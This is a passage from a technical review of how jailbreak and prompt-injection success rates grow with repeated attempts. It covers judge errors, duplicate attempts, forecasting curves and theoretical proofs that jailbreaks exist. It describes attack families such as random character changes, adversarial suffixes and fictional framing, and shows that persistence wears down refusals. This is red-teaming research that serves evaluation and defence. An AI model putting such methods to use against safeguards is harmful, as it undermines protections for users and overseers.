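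Most of the successful searches needed only one or two rounds of revision, and Franco concludes that further rounds gain the attacker little. A test set with a few easy requests and many hard ones would produce the same pattern. The result is weaker evidence about the hard requests, because the searches ended after at most a dozen rounds. The three models also had different weak points: Opus 4.8 on technical subjects such as writing exploits, Fable 5 on misinformation, and Fable 5.1 on psychological manipulation. In the 2024 experiment, by contrast, largely the same requests were hard across different companies' models.

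Developers publish some results for repeated attempts in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. Anthropic's figures are for prompt injection, the technique used in the agent hijacking that CAISI measured. In the cards, k is the number of attempts.

The results depend heavily on the setting. According to VentureBeat, the card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, reports no successes in 200 attempts when the model worked in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a computer through the screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Over 200 attempts, the chance of at least one success rose to 78.6%, or 57.1% with additional safeguards. If the attempts had been independent, each with the same 17.8% chance, the figure would have passed 99% after about 24 attempts. The much slower rise suggests that some tasks were far harder to hijack than others, or that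 many attempts were alike.

Later models did better, on different tests. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives a success rate of 0.1% for one attempt and near zero even for 100, over 19 scenarios. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, which came out in September, has results for up to 15 attempts over 37 scenarios:

| Model | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 15 |
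|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The best model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 9.2% at 15 attempts, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%.

At rates this low, success is still rising almost in proportion to the number of attempts. If each attempt on Opus 5 had an independent 0.4% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts would be 5.8%, not far above the measured 4.8%. Fifteen attempts are too few to show whether the curve would later flatten. The figures for Fable 5.1 rest on only five successful attacks in about 7,100 runs.

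Two features of the test probably favour the defender. Gray Swan, which built it, drew the 1,804 attacks from public competitions against other models and did not adapt them to the models in the table. Anthropic's blocking classifiers were also active, and in 23% of the runs they triggered a switch from Fable 5.1 to the older Opus 4.8. The attacks succeeded about equally rarely on both models, so the switch made no visible difference in this test.

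For ordinary harmful requests, the cards mostly report averages, even where the developer repeated each request. Anthropic ran 61 malicious coding requests ten times each on Claude Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards. The model refused 90.3% of the time, so about 59 of the 610 runs did not end in a refusal. If those 59 runs were concentrated in as few requests as possible, ten attempts would avoid refusal at least once on 10% of the requests. If they were spread as widely as possible, the figure would be 97%. Calculating the actual figure requires the results for each request, not just the average.

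In its announcement of GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also says in its safety overview that the improvement extends to longer interactions. As with the 90.3%, the average alone does not show how much the refusals slow a persistent attacker.

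## How judge errors and duplicate attempts distort success rates

A judge that wrongly flags one harmless reply in a thousand is accurate enough for most single-attempt tests. Over many attempts, though, its errors add up in the same way as real successes. Let f be the false-positive rate, the chance that the judge flags a reply that is in fact harmless. If the errors are independent, a request that never really breaks has a

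1 − (1 − f)^N

chance of at least one false success in N attempts. With f = 0.1%, the chance is 9.5% after 100 attempts and 63% after 1,000. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a judge with a 1% error rate, which would report a false success on 39.5% of requests after only 50 attempts.

Missed successes usually do less damage. A judge that misses a random fifth of them in effect lowers p by a fifth. For a request with p = 1%, the chance of recording a success within 100 attempts then falls from 63% to 55%, and the gap closes as N grows. The damage is greater if the judge always misses a certain kind of answer, because a request that draws only such answers will appear to have p = 0. One judge that Nguyen and colleagues tested found no successes in 150 trials of a fictional-framing attack, while another judge counted 56.

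False positives can completely hide a statistical ceiling. If a judge marks failed attempts as successes at rate f, requests with p = 0 appear to have p = f, so the reported ASR@N climbs towards 100% as N grows, whether or not there is a ceiling.

### How checking the flags can create a false ceiling

Having people check the flagged replies removes false successes. But if the program stopped at the first flag and that flag was false, the request can be recorded as unbroken even though further attempts would have broken it. This apparently happened with Claude 3 Opus in the Best-of-N experiment.

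If the judge catches every real success, the probability that the first flag on a request is genuine is about p/(p + f). The table shows the effect for f = 0.1% and up to 10,000 attempts.

| Per-attempt probability p | True chance of breaking | Reported if every flag counts | Reported if the run stops at the first flag and a reviewer rejects false ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 91% |
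| 0.1% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 50% |
| 0.01% | 63% | over 99.9% | 9% |
| 0 | 0 | over 99.9% | 0 |

In the last column, the reported ASR levels off at the average of p/(p + f) over the requests as attempts increase, even if every request would eventually break. Resuming the run whenever a reviewer rejects a flag fixes this.

### How much judges disagree

Nguyen and colleagues took 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public test set, and sent each one unchanged to Llama 2-7B, a small open-weight model from 2023. With one attempt per request, none succeeded according to any of their three judges. With 100 attempts per request at temperature 0.8, the attack success rate was 100% according to a program that looks for refusal phrases, 80% according to a trained classifier, and 50% according to a language model that scored how specific and convincing each answer was. The researchers read the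 answers informally and estimated a rate of about 42%.

The 100% means only that every request got at least one reply without a listed refusal phrase. Some of those replies were incoherent text containing words from the request. The same program gave a 96% success rate to an attack that translates requests into less widely used languages, while the strictest judge gave it 2.7%. On one model, 31 of the 50 final replies only translated the request back into English.

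The manual review had no formal criteria, so 42% is a rough figure, but it still suggests that repetition alone succeeded on a substantial share of the requests. Nguyen and colleagues do not establish how much of the increase reflects real lapses in refusal and how much comes from sampling more garbled text that can fool a judge.

Small differences between judges also grow with the number of attempts. *Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu et al., 2026) scored the same 310,000 replies from open-weight models with two judges. GPT-5 mini was instructed to check whether the reply carried out the harmful task, while WildGuard is a safety classifier that also reacts to harmful intent. In one test, GPT-5 mini flagged 0.03% of replies and WildGuard flagged 0.12%, which meant 3 and 12 broken requests out of 100 after 100 attempts at each. In the worst case, they counted 41 and 99. The defence in that test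 paraphrased each request, and WildGuard flagged replies that merely repeated the harmful wording.

Zhang and colleagues point out that the standard HarmBench scoring software records a failed call to the judge as a safe reply. An outage or an exhausted quota therefore lowers the ASR without producing an error message.

### An audit of four million replies

Biroli checked two automated judges against human labels on a run large enough to look for a ceiling. The run consisted of 10,000 attempts at each of 400 AdvBench requests on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, with random noise added to the model's internal representation of the request each time. Both judges scored all four million replies. Biroli then labelled 500 of them by hand without seeing the judges' verdicts, counting a reply as harmful even if it gave only part of the requested content or a degraded version of it.

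| Judge | Replies flagged | Share of flags that were harmful | Requests unbroken after 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 4.4% | 14% | 0 of 400 |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.28% | 79% | 5 of 400 |
| Both must agree | 0.13% | 88% | 39 of 400 |

The same replies therefore give an ASR@10,000 of 100%, 99% or 90%, depending on the judge. A reader who saw only the 100% figure would conclude that this attack has no ceiling on this test set, while one who saw only the 90% figure might suspect a ceiling near that level.

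Granite Guardian did worst on the hardest requests, which matter most for a ceiling. On the 20 hardest, only 2 of the 97 labelled replies that it alone had flagged were harmful. Biroli estimates that it wrongly flagged about 1.4% of all replies to these requests. At that rate, a request that never produces a harmful reply has a 99% chance of being counted as a success within about 330 attempts. This is a general problem, because real successes become rarer as requests get harder, but false flags don't necessarily become rarer too.

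Even 79% precision is low for a run of this length. If 21% of the HarmBench classifier's flags were false, it made about six false flags per request over 10,000 attempts. If those errors were spread evenly across requests, they alone would have caused nearly every request to be counted as a successful jailbreak.

The judges also missed harmful replies. Of 96 labelled replies that both judges had passed as harmless, 3 were harmful. If that share held for all 3.8 million such replies, the judges would have missed more than 100,000 harmful ones, several times the number they caught. The estimate rests on only three replies, but some of the 39 "unbroken" requests may have drawn harmful replies that the judges missed.

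### Attempts that only repeat each other

The formula for ASR@N assumes that each attempt gives the attacker a fresh chance. Zhang and colleagues found that some of their attempts were effectively duplicates. One of their attacks turned each request into a single fixed prompt, which they sent 100 times to a target model running at temperature 0 with a fixed random seed. The replies could differ only through small numerical variations in the software running the model.

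The researchers found the fault when they counted the distinct prompts before a larger run. Reading the replies one by one would not have revealed it, because every stored reply was a real answer from the model. The researchers then audited 95 stored experiments, found the same fault in several earlier rounds, and repeated the main set of tests at temperature 1.

Exact duplicates create another false ceiling. If all 100 attempts at a request are identical, they all succeed or all fail, so ASR@100 equals ASR@1 and the curve is flat.

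As a check, Zhang and colleagues recommend counting the distinct replies to each request, dividing by N, and reporting the median over all requests. In their corrected main tests, the value was between 0.97 and 1. A low value needs an explanation but does not prove a fault, because a filter may return the same stock refusal every time it blocks a prompt.

An attempt can also be a duplicate for one part of a system but not for another. In one test with 100 requests, Zhang and colleagues sent a fixed prompt for each request 100 times through a classifier that screened only the prompt. The classifier let all the copies through for 10 requests, none for 86, and some for the remaining 4. The model behind the classifier could answer each copy differently, but the attacker had little more than one chance per request to get past the classifier.

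### Calculating ASR@N from a finite set of attempts

A test that has stored M attempts at each request can also give the success rate for any smaller number N. Suppose s of the M attempts at one request succeeded. If N of them are picked at random without replacement, the chance that at least one is a success is

1 − C(M − s, N) / C(M, N)

where C(M, N) is the number of ways to choose N items from M. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain only failures. If there are fewer than N failures, every choice includes a success and the chance is 1. Zhang and colleagues average this quantity over all requests to get ASR@N.

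With 2 successes in 100 stored attempts, for example, the formula gives a 19.1% chance of success within 10 attempts. Estimating p as 2/100 and using 1 − (1 − p)^N gives 18.3%. This simpler method is too low on average, and the error can be large. With one success in 100 stored attempts, it gives only a 63% chance of success within 100 attempts, while the exact formula gives 100%.

If attempts are independent, the exact formula is correct on average for any N up to M. It does not apply to larger N. The formula can still be calculated when the data contain duplicates, but the result then describes the stored replies, not what an attacker could achieve.

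Even a correctly calculated result can be noisy when successes are rare. When Zhang and colleagues repeated one test with a new random seed and different hardware, the success rate per attempt barely changed, from 0.22% to 0.20%, but the number of requests broken within 100 attempts fell from 15 to 8. With only about 20 successes in 10,000 attempts, the number of different requests broken depends largely on luck.

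Standard error bars may not capture this distortion. Zhang and colleagues calculated their error bars by resampling the stored results, which can drop a request's only success but can't add a success to a request that had none. In a simulation with a true ASR@100 of 63.4%, only 4% of the resulting 95% intervals contained the true value.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

*The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) examines whether an attack succeeds every time instead of at least once. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p for a given request, the expected share of requests on which all N attempts succeed is E[p^N]. A request with p = 50% has a 99.9% chance of at least one success in ten attempts, but a 0.1% chance of ten successes. As N grows, E[p^N] falls towards the share of requests with p exactly 1, whereas ASR@N rises towards the share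 with p above zero.

ASR@N is the useful measure for an attacker who needs one answer and can recognise it. Someone who wants a prompt that works whenever they send it needs repeatability, which is often poor. Most of the successful prompts in the Best-of-N experiment failed when Hughes and colleagues sent them again.

Monteuuis and colleagues tested five open-weight models against Best-of-N sampling and three attacks in which a language model writes the prompts. When they required ten harmful verdicts in a row instead of one, the attack success rate fell by 12 to 24 percentage points in all 11 combinations of attack, model and judge. One attack's success rate fell from 96% to 80%.

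The attack success rate (ASR) fell because the judges were language models running at a temperature above zero. With the judge's temperature at 0, the ASR was the same for one verdict and for ten. The experiment therefore provides good evidence that verdicts are unstable, but little evidence about whether the jailbreaks are repeatable.

Requiring several verdicts on the same reply reduces random errors. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies and its errors are independent, three verdicts on a harmless reply will all be wrong only once in a million. Repetition doesn't correct systematic errors, such as always flagging a reply for repeating the request. In Biroli's audit, Granite Guardian applied a fixed threshold, and about six in seven of its flags were still wrong.

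### Why published rates are often not comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues say that success rates can be compared only if they describe the same quantity and the tests measure it accurately. They show that a well-known comparison failed the first condition. In 2023, Huang and colleagues reported an ASR of 89% for varying a model's generation settings, compared with 31% for an automated search for strings that weaken refusal. The 89% came from the best of 392 replies to each request, while the 31% came from a single reply.

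Chouldechova and colleagues then ran a similar test on two Llama 2 models. The success rate for one attempt stayed near 20% under most settings, but the rate for 49 attempts rose with temperature. At higher temperatures, p fell for many requests but rose slightly from almost zero for others, and these small increases had more effect over 49 attempts.

A fair comparison also needs a baseline with the same number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 requests from an earlier study of 17 attacks and sent each one unchanged to Llama 2 7B 50 times at a very high temperature. At least one attempt succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 attacks had scored 88% with about the same number of attempts, and most of the others had scored below 60%. The studies used different judges, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but much of the success credited to elaborate attacks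 may come from repetition.

Some of those requests were not harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues found that only one of the ten requests on political activities would clearly break OpenAI's policy if answered. Including harmless requests raises the ASR even though answering them is not a safety failure.

The number of attempts can reverse the ranking of two attacks. On one small model, Nguyen and colleagues measured a 64% success rate for an attack that rewrites the request, using five searches, and 32% for one that uses fictional framing, with one reply. When they gave the rewriting attack one search and the fictional framing five replies, the rates were 16% and 66%.

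Judge errors can distort a comparison between models even when the same judge scores both. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models have the same true success rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. The judge would report a 60% success rate for the first model if it caught 90% of real successes and wrongly flagged 30% of failures. It would report 46% for the second if it caught 76% of real successes and wrongly flagged 16% of failures. They also cite a published test in which changing the judge reversed the order of two Claude models. One judge gave 24% for Haiku and 40% for Sonnet, while the other gave 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

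### What a report of ASR@N should state

When N is large, the judge's false-positive rate, f, has to be very low. To keep false successes below 1% of unbreakable requests at 10,000 attempts, f must be about one in a million. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about three million harmless replies with no false flags. It is usually more practical to have people check the flagged replies, resume the run after each false alarm, and read a sample of unflagged replies to estimate how many successes the judge misses.

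The recommendations of Chouldechova, Nguyen, Zhang, Monteuuis and their colleagues overlap considerably. Together with the arithmetic above, they suggest that a report of ASR@N should state:

- the model version, its settings and any filters around it
- the harmful requests, how the testers chose them and what counts as a success
- the number of attempts per request, and whether the program resumed after a rejected flag
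- the median share of distinct replies, with an explanation if it is low
- the judge's version, instructions and temperature, the number of failed calls, and its error rates against human labels for each model and attack, including on the hardest requests
- the result of sending the unchanged requests the same number of times
- the variation between complete repeat runs
- the number of attempts and confirmed successes for each request, so that others can recalculate ASR@N and see which requests never broke

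## Whether measured curves can reveal a ceiling

Testing each request with 10,000 attempts is expensive, and a statistical ceiling may become visible only after many more. Researchers have therefore tried to forecast ASR@N at large N from far fewer attempts. Some of these forecasts are accurate over the range testers can check. They are much less useful for finding a ceiling, because the chosen formula largely determines whether the forecast curve has one.

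### Forecasting from 100 attempts

The simplest forecast estimates each request's p as its share of successful attempts and puts that value into 1 − (1 − p)^N. This goes wrong for requests with no successes, because their estimated p is zero and the forecast leaves them unbroken at every N. The forecast therefore cannot exceed the success rate already reached in the test. A request with one success in 100 attempts gets an estimated p of 1%, which makes it almost certain to break within 1,000 attempts. As a result, a forecast of ASR@1000 from 100 attempts is almost equal to ASR@100, and this method will show a ceiling in any test where some requests remain unbroken.

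Feng and colleagues developed an alternative called SABER, which fits one Beta distribution to the results for all requests together. If p follows a Beta distribution with parameters α and β, the chance that a randomly chosen request has s successes in n attempts is

C(n, s) · B(α + s, β + n − s) / B(α, β)

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s attempts out of n, and B is the constant from the Beta density. A computer searches for the α and β that make the observed counts most likely. A request that failed 100 times then suggests a low p, but not necessarily p = 0.

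For large N, the Beta distribution makes the unbroken share proportional to N^(−α). Going from n to N attempts therefore multiplies the unbroken share by (n/N)^α. Starting from the measured ASR@n, the forecast is

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) · (n/N)^α

Feng and colleagues call this the anchored version, because it starts from a measured point on the curve and uses only α from the fit. They tested it on 159 HarmBench requests with three attacks, two models and two judges. For each of the 12 combinations they made 10,000 attempts per request, picked 100 of them at random, and used those to forecast ASR@1000. The table shows two of the results, both for GPT-4.1-mini with the HarmBench classifier as judge.

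| Attack | Measured ASR@1000 | Naive forecast | SABER forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model that writes adversarial text | 75.2% | 63.4% | 74.3% |
| Random changes to letters | 92.6% | 77.2% | 89.4% |

The second row can be checked roughly by hand. The naive forecast implies that about 77% of the requests broke within 100 attempts, which leaves 23%. The fitted α for this combination is 0.37, so ten times as many attempts should leave 43% of those unbroken, or about 10% of the test set. For the trained model α is only 0.16, and a tenfold increase leaves 69%. A larger α thus means that success grows faster with N. (One sentence in the paper says the reverse, but its formulas agree with this.)

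Across all 12 combinations, the average error was 1.66 percentage points for SABER and 12.04 for the naive method. SABER's largest error was about 6 points, and nine of its 12 forecasts were too low. Errors look larger in forecasts of how many attempts it takes to reach a given success rate. In three cases, the measured number of attempts for a 95% rate was 484, 320 and 223, and forecasts from 200 attempts gave 466, 382 and 197, respectively.

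These forecasts reach only ten times beyond the data, on one test set and two fairly small models. They also cannot produce a ceiling, since a plain Beta distribution puts no requests at exactly p = 0. Feng and colleagues tested the distribution's fit to their data, and it passed in nine of the 12 combinations. They attribute the three failures partly to an unusually high number of requests that nearly always or nearly never broke. Unbreakable requests would produce an excess of requests that nearly never broke, but so would very hard ones.

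Adding a share π of unbreakable requests to the formula would let it represent a ceiling, but the data may not be able to determine π. The earlier example, with 5% of requests at p = 0, has an ASR of about 70% at 100 attempts and 85% at 1,000. A power law with no ceiling and a tail exponent of 0.30 passes through the same two points. At 10,000 attempts, the example reaches 91% and the power law 92.5%, a gap smaller than the sampling error of a test with 159 requests. The difference becomes clear only much later. At a million attempts, the example reaches 94% and the power law 98%.

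### Why a straight line can mislead

Hughes and colleagues made their forecasts by fitting a straight line to the curve on logarithmic axes. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) criticises this method. Pass@k is the equivalent of ASR@N for mathematics and coding problems, and the same arithmetic applies to both. An ordinary line fit ignores that the points on such a curve are not independent, because they all come from the same attempts, and that some are much noisier than others.

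A more serious problem is that the slope at small N may differ from the slope at large N. Kazdan and colleagues describe a case in which the unbroken share is the sum of two power laws, one large but shrinking quickly and the other small but shrinking slowly. Suppose it is

0.9 · N^(−0.8) + 0.1 · N^(−0.1)

After ten attempts, 22% of the requests remain unbroken. Extending a line through the results for the first and tenth attempts gives a forecast of 0.24% unbroken after 10,000 attempts, but the formula gives 4% because the slow part dominates by then. The forecast would therefore be too optimistic for the attacker, understating the share of unbroken requests by a factor of about 17.

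Kazdan and colleagues also fit a Beta distribution to the success counts, and add a rule that directs more of a tester's samples to the problems that look hardest. Their method predicted as well as or better than the earlier methods for every model and sample size they tested. It assumes that every p is above zero and below one, so it too excludes a ceiling. It also assumes that p stays the same across attempts, so it does not apply to adaptive attacks.

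### Three proposed shapes

Researchers disagree about the shape of the curve at large N. Their proposals are easiest to compare by the local exponent, which is how steeply the unbroken share falls at a given N on logarithmic axes. If the local exponent is 0.3, about half of the unbroken requests remain unbroken after ten times as many attempts, and if it is 1, a tenth do.

| Proposed shape | Unbroken share at large N | Local exponent as N grows |
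|---|---|---|
| Fixed power law (Hughes and colleagues; Feng and colleagues) | C · N^(−b) | stays at b |
| Power law that becomes exponential (Halder and colleagues) | C · N^(−ν) · e^(−μN) | ν + μN, so it eventually rises steeply |
| Log-normal (Biroli) | shrinks faster than any power law | rises slowly, roughly with log N |
| Power law with a ceiling, for comparison | π + (1 − π) · C · N^(−b) | falls towards zero |

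The first three shapes all end at 100%. Their proponents disagree about how quickly the hardest requests break, and settling that in favor of one shape would not show that real models have no ceiling. The last row suggests looking instead for a fall in the local exponent. A ceiling should cause one, but the sum of two power laws also does so for a while.

The evidence for the exponential shape comes from attacks that add machine-generated text to a harmful request. Halder and colleagues tested two automated ways of finding such text on several Llama and OLMo models. The added text bent the curve for Llama-3.2-3B away from a power law, but the curve for a stronger model, which they call GPT-Turbo-4.5, stayed nearly straight. They conclude that the shape depends on how strong the attack is relative to the model's safety training. They report that the main trends held for models from 3 billion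 to 70 billion parameters and for both AdvBench and HarmBench.

A simplified model borrowed from the physics of disordered magnets offers a possible explanation for the change from a power law to exponential decay. In the model, each possible reply is a string of two-valued symbols, and the likely replies fall into clusters, some of which count as unsafe. Adversarial text acts like a magnetic field that moves probability towards the unsafe clusters. When the field is weak, some requests remain almost perfectly safe, which produces the power law. A strong field leaves no such requests, so the decay becomes exponential. The model shows how the change could arise, but real replies are far more complicated than strings of two-valued symbols.

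### Biroli's case for a rising exponent

Biroli argues that the exponent was never fixed. He tested five open-weight models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, but only the 3B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct had the full test of 10,000 attempts at each of 400 AdvBench requests. Most of the runs added random noise inside the model, which requires access to its weights, though the results of a smaller run that changed letters at random fitted the same kind of distribution.

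His theory treats a harmful reply as the crossing of a barrier. For one request in one wording, the chance of success is

e^(−A − h/T)

or 1 if the formula gives more than that. A is a barrier that belongs to the request, h is a second barrier that varies at random with the wording, and T is the temperature. Averaging over wordings gives the request's per-attempt success probability, which can be written as p = e^(−E). E is then the height of the combined barrier, and each increase of 2.3 in E divides p by ten.

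Biroli found that E follows roughly a bell curve across requests, so p is roughly log-normal. A log-normal distribution differs from a Beta distribution in the number of extremely hard requests. After N attempts, the unbroken requests are mostly those with p below 1/N, or E above log N. Each tenfold increase in N breaks a constant fraction of these if p follows a Beta distribution, but a growing fraction if p is log-normal, because the tail of a bell curve thins out faster and faster.

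Biroli's fit for the 7B model gives E a mean of 6.74 and a standard deviation of 2.25, with a reply counted as harmful only if two automated judges agreed that it was. The first row of the table shows the unbroken share calculated from this mean and standard deviation. The second row shows a power law that matches the first row at 100 and 1,000 attempts.

| Attempts per request | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1 million |
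|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbroken, log-normal | 73% | 39% | 12% | 1.7% | 0.1% |
| Unbroken, fixed power law | 73% | 39% | 21% | 11% | 6% |

The measured share at 10,000 attempts was 43 requests out of 400, or 11%, which is much closer to the log-normal value. The local exponent also rose throughout the range where Biroli could measure it. With the HarmBench classifier as judge, it was 0.13 at 30 attempts, 0.24 at 100, 0.53 at 1,000 and 0.65 at 3,000. The log-normal fit gives 0.13, 0.23, 0.48 and 0.63 at the same points. A power law of the kind Hughes and colleagues used, fitted to the first 100 attempts, gives a local exponent that never goes above 0.28.

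Biroli compared forecasts of the share of requests still unbroken after 100 to 10,000 attempts, for both Qwen models and three ways of judging the replies. The log-normal law was off by an average factor of 1.05 to 1.23, the Beta distribution by 1.25 to 1.95, and the power law by 1.4 to 20. When he fitted the laws to a random half of the requests and used them to forecast the other half, the log-normal again did better than the Beta.

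This comparison doesn't show that 100 attempts are enough. The log-normal fit used 30,000 replies per request (300 to each of 100 wordings), so the forecast covered more wordings but no more replies. SABER is meant for tests with far less data. All the full runs also used small models from one family, and the exponents that Schaeffer and colleagues estimated for commercial models came from a different attack.

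Another test set gave a less decisive result. Biroli made 1,950 attempts at each of 200 HarmBench requests on the 3B model. Under the stricter judging, 86 requests never succeeded if one judge's flag was enough, and 135 never succeeded if both judges had to flag the reply. The forecasts from all three laws were then almost equally accurate, because the attempts covered only the early part of the curve, which did not distinguish between the laws.

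### Whether the exponential drop is real

Biroli attributes the exponential drop that Halder and colleagues observed to the hardest request in a finite test set, which eventually determines the whole curve. In his data for the 3B model, with Granite Guardian as judge, the local exponent jumped from about 2 to about 100 at that point. When he repeated the calculation on random subsets of the requests, the curves for smaller subsets turned exponential earlier.

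This is good evidence that a small test set can produce the effect. If p had a real minimum across all possible requests, the turning point would stop moving once the subset was large enough. Biroli's turning point kept moving as he added requests, but 400 requests may be too few to show where it would settle.

Judge errors complicate both accounts. A false-positive rate of f multiplies the apparent unbroken share by roughly e^(−fN), which has the same form as the exponential term in Halder and colleagues' theorem, with f in place of μ. Biroli's turning point came at about 110 attempts, and nearly all the flags raised only by Granite Guardian on the hardest requests were false. With the more accurate HarmBench classifier, his fitted law has its turning point at about 20,000 attempts, beyond the end of the run. Halder and colleagues used another small language model, Mistral-7B, as their judge,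 and even a false-positive rate of 0.1% would bend a curve noticeably by 1,000 attempts.

Halder and colleagues published their account of the work in June 2026, before Biroli's paper, and do not appear to have replied to him as of December. A larger test set with human-checked successes would help separate the explanations. Biroli's would be favoured if the drop kept moving to larger N as requests were added, and a real minimum in p if the drop stayed at the same N.

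### What requests that never break can show

A single genuine success proves that a request's p is above zero. No number of failures can prove that p is zero, but failures do limit how large it is likely to be. If n independent attempts all fail, the largest p that would produce this result at least 5% of the time is

1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

This gives an upper limit on p of about 3% after 100 failures, 0.3% after 1,000 and 0.03% after 10,000. At p = 0.03%, an attacker would need about 2,300 attempts for an even chance of success. Ruling out a p above one in a million takes about three million failures, and even then an attacker could succeed by making more attempts.

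The same calculation applies to the requests in a test set, which are only a sample of the harmful requests people might send. In two of the tests by Zhang and colleagues, an attack succeeded on none of 100 requests. They used a slightly more cautious form of the bound and put the upper limit on the attack's general success rate at 3.6%.

Biroli's 43 unbroken requests on the 7B model failed 430,000 times in total, but those attempts can't be pooled to conclude that p is below 3/430,000. The 43 requests were selected because every attempt failed, so the calculation leaves out similar requests that happened to succeed. If 117 requests each had a p of one in 10,000, about 43 of them would remain unbroken by chance after 10,000 attempts each.

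Biroli's log-normal law predicts that 12% of requests, or about 47 of 400, remain unbroken after 10,000 attempts, even though every request has a positive p and ASR would eventually reach 100%. The observed count of 43 is close to this prediction, so it can be explained without a ceiling. A few of the 43 could still have a p of exactly zero. If 1% of all requests were unbreakable, the local exponent would fall by only about a tenth when 11% of requests remained unbroken, and a change that small is hard to distinguish from noise.

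Some requests that never succeeded in one of Biroli's runs succeeded in another. If a success requires both judges to flag the reply, 39 requests had no success on the 3B model in the run of 10,000 attempts, but only 23 had none in the separate run with 30,000 replies per request. At least 16 of the 39 must therefore have succeeded in the second run. For the 7B model, the numbers were 43 and 36, so at least 7 succeeded. A few of these successes may be false, since about one in eight of the jointly flagged replies that Biroli checked on the 3B model was flagged wrongly. Even so, a request's failure in 10,000 attempts is a poor guide to whether it would fail in a longer attack.

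### Measuring small probabilities directly

Someone with access to a model's token probabilities can study rare behaviour without counting successes, by multiplying those probabilities to find the chance of one particular reply. This works even when the reply is far too unlikely to observe by sampling. Jones and colleagues used this method to forecast the probability that the most successful prompt in a large collection would obtain a harmful reply.

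A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 prompts about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each prompt, the study computed q, the probability that the model under test would give a specific harmful reply. It then used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest q among 10,000 to 90,000 others from the same source.

The method relies on extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Jones and colleagues convert each probability to a score, x = −log(−log q), which rises with q. Under fairly general conditions, the top of a distribution approaches one of three standard forms. They assume the form known as the Gumbel distribution, for which

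log(share of prompts scoring above x) ≈ a · x + b

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the small sample. Setting the share to 1/n gives the score expected from the best of n prompts. With 1,000 prompts, for example, the top ten show how quickly the score rises between the best one in 100 and the best one in 1,000, and the line extends that trend to the best one in 100,000.

When Jones and colleagues forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, the result was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Over all their settings the figure was 72%, and some of the misses must have been very large, because the average error was a factor of about 50. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. (Jones and colleagues call that method log-normal, but it describes different quantities from Biroli's law,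 so its failure does not count against him.)

A specific reply is only one of many that could help an attacker, so in a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 or 500 replies to each of 10,000 prompts and looked for a keyword that signalled useful instructions. Forecasts of the highest success probability were off by 17 percentage points on average. Three quarters of the time, they correctly predicted whether it would exceed 50%.

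A developer can use these forecasts to learn that a jailbreak absent from a small test is likely to appear after release. The forecasts assume that later prompts come from the same source as the tested ones, an assumption that fails if attackers adapt to the model. They also describe the most successful prompts, while a statistical ceiling depends on the requests that are hardest to jailbreak. Even a good forecast for the best of a million prompts about one substance would not show whether p is zero for some other request.

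## Theoretical arguments that jailbreaks cannot be ruled out

No number of failed attempts can prove that p is zero, so some researchers have instead tried to prove that a jailbreak must exist. Their theorems mostly concern the whole space of possible prompts, which is far larger than the set any one attack can produce. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^250 prompts of 50 tokens. If one of them draws a harmful answer, a jailbreak exists. But an attack that only changes letters at random may never produce that prompt, so it may still have a statistical ceiling.

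A proof that a jailbreak exists also does not show whether anyone can find it, or how much effort that would take. Similarly, anyone could in principle guess a 128-bit encryption key, but it would take around 10^38 guesses.

The simplest argument that jailbreaks exist needs no special prompt. As Jiang and Haghtalab (2025) note in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, a GPT-style model gives every token a probability above zero at every step, so every finite reply, including harmful ones, has some chance of appearing. For an unfiltered model at temperature 1, that makes p positive for every request and removes the statistical ceiling. But the chance can be extremely small. If a harmful answer is 200 tokens long and the model gives each token a 1% probability, that exact answer appears about once in 10^400 attempts. Software that discards unlikely tokens before sampling can make the chance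 exactly zero.

### How a long prompt could bring out a rare behaviour

In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) describe conditions under which a prompt can make a rare behaviour common. They treat the model as a mixture of two sources of text:

P = w · P₋ + (1 − w) · P₊

P₋ behaves badly and P₊ behaves well. Before the model has seen any prompt, P₋ has weight w, which safety training makes small. A prompt shifts the weights as evidence shifts odds, so text that P₋ is more likely to produce than P₊ raises the weight of P₋.

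Suppose that each sentence drawn from P₋ adds at least d, on average, to the logarithm of the odds in its favour. After n such sentences, the odds of P₋ against P₊ are roughly

w / (1 − w) · e^(dn)

Wolf and colleagues score behaviour from −1 (very bad) to 1 (very good) and assume that the average score of P₋ never rises above some negative number γ, whatever the prompt. Their main theorem states that some prompt brings the average score of the whole model below γ + ε, and that the following number of sentences is enough:

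(1/d) · (log(1/w) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

The table compares this with repeating a request, for d = 5, ε = 0.01 and a P₋ that always gives the harmful answer.

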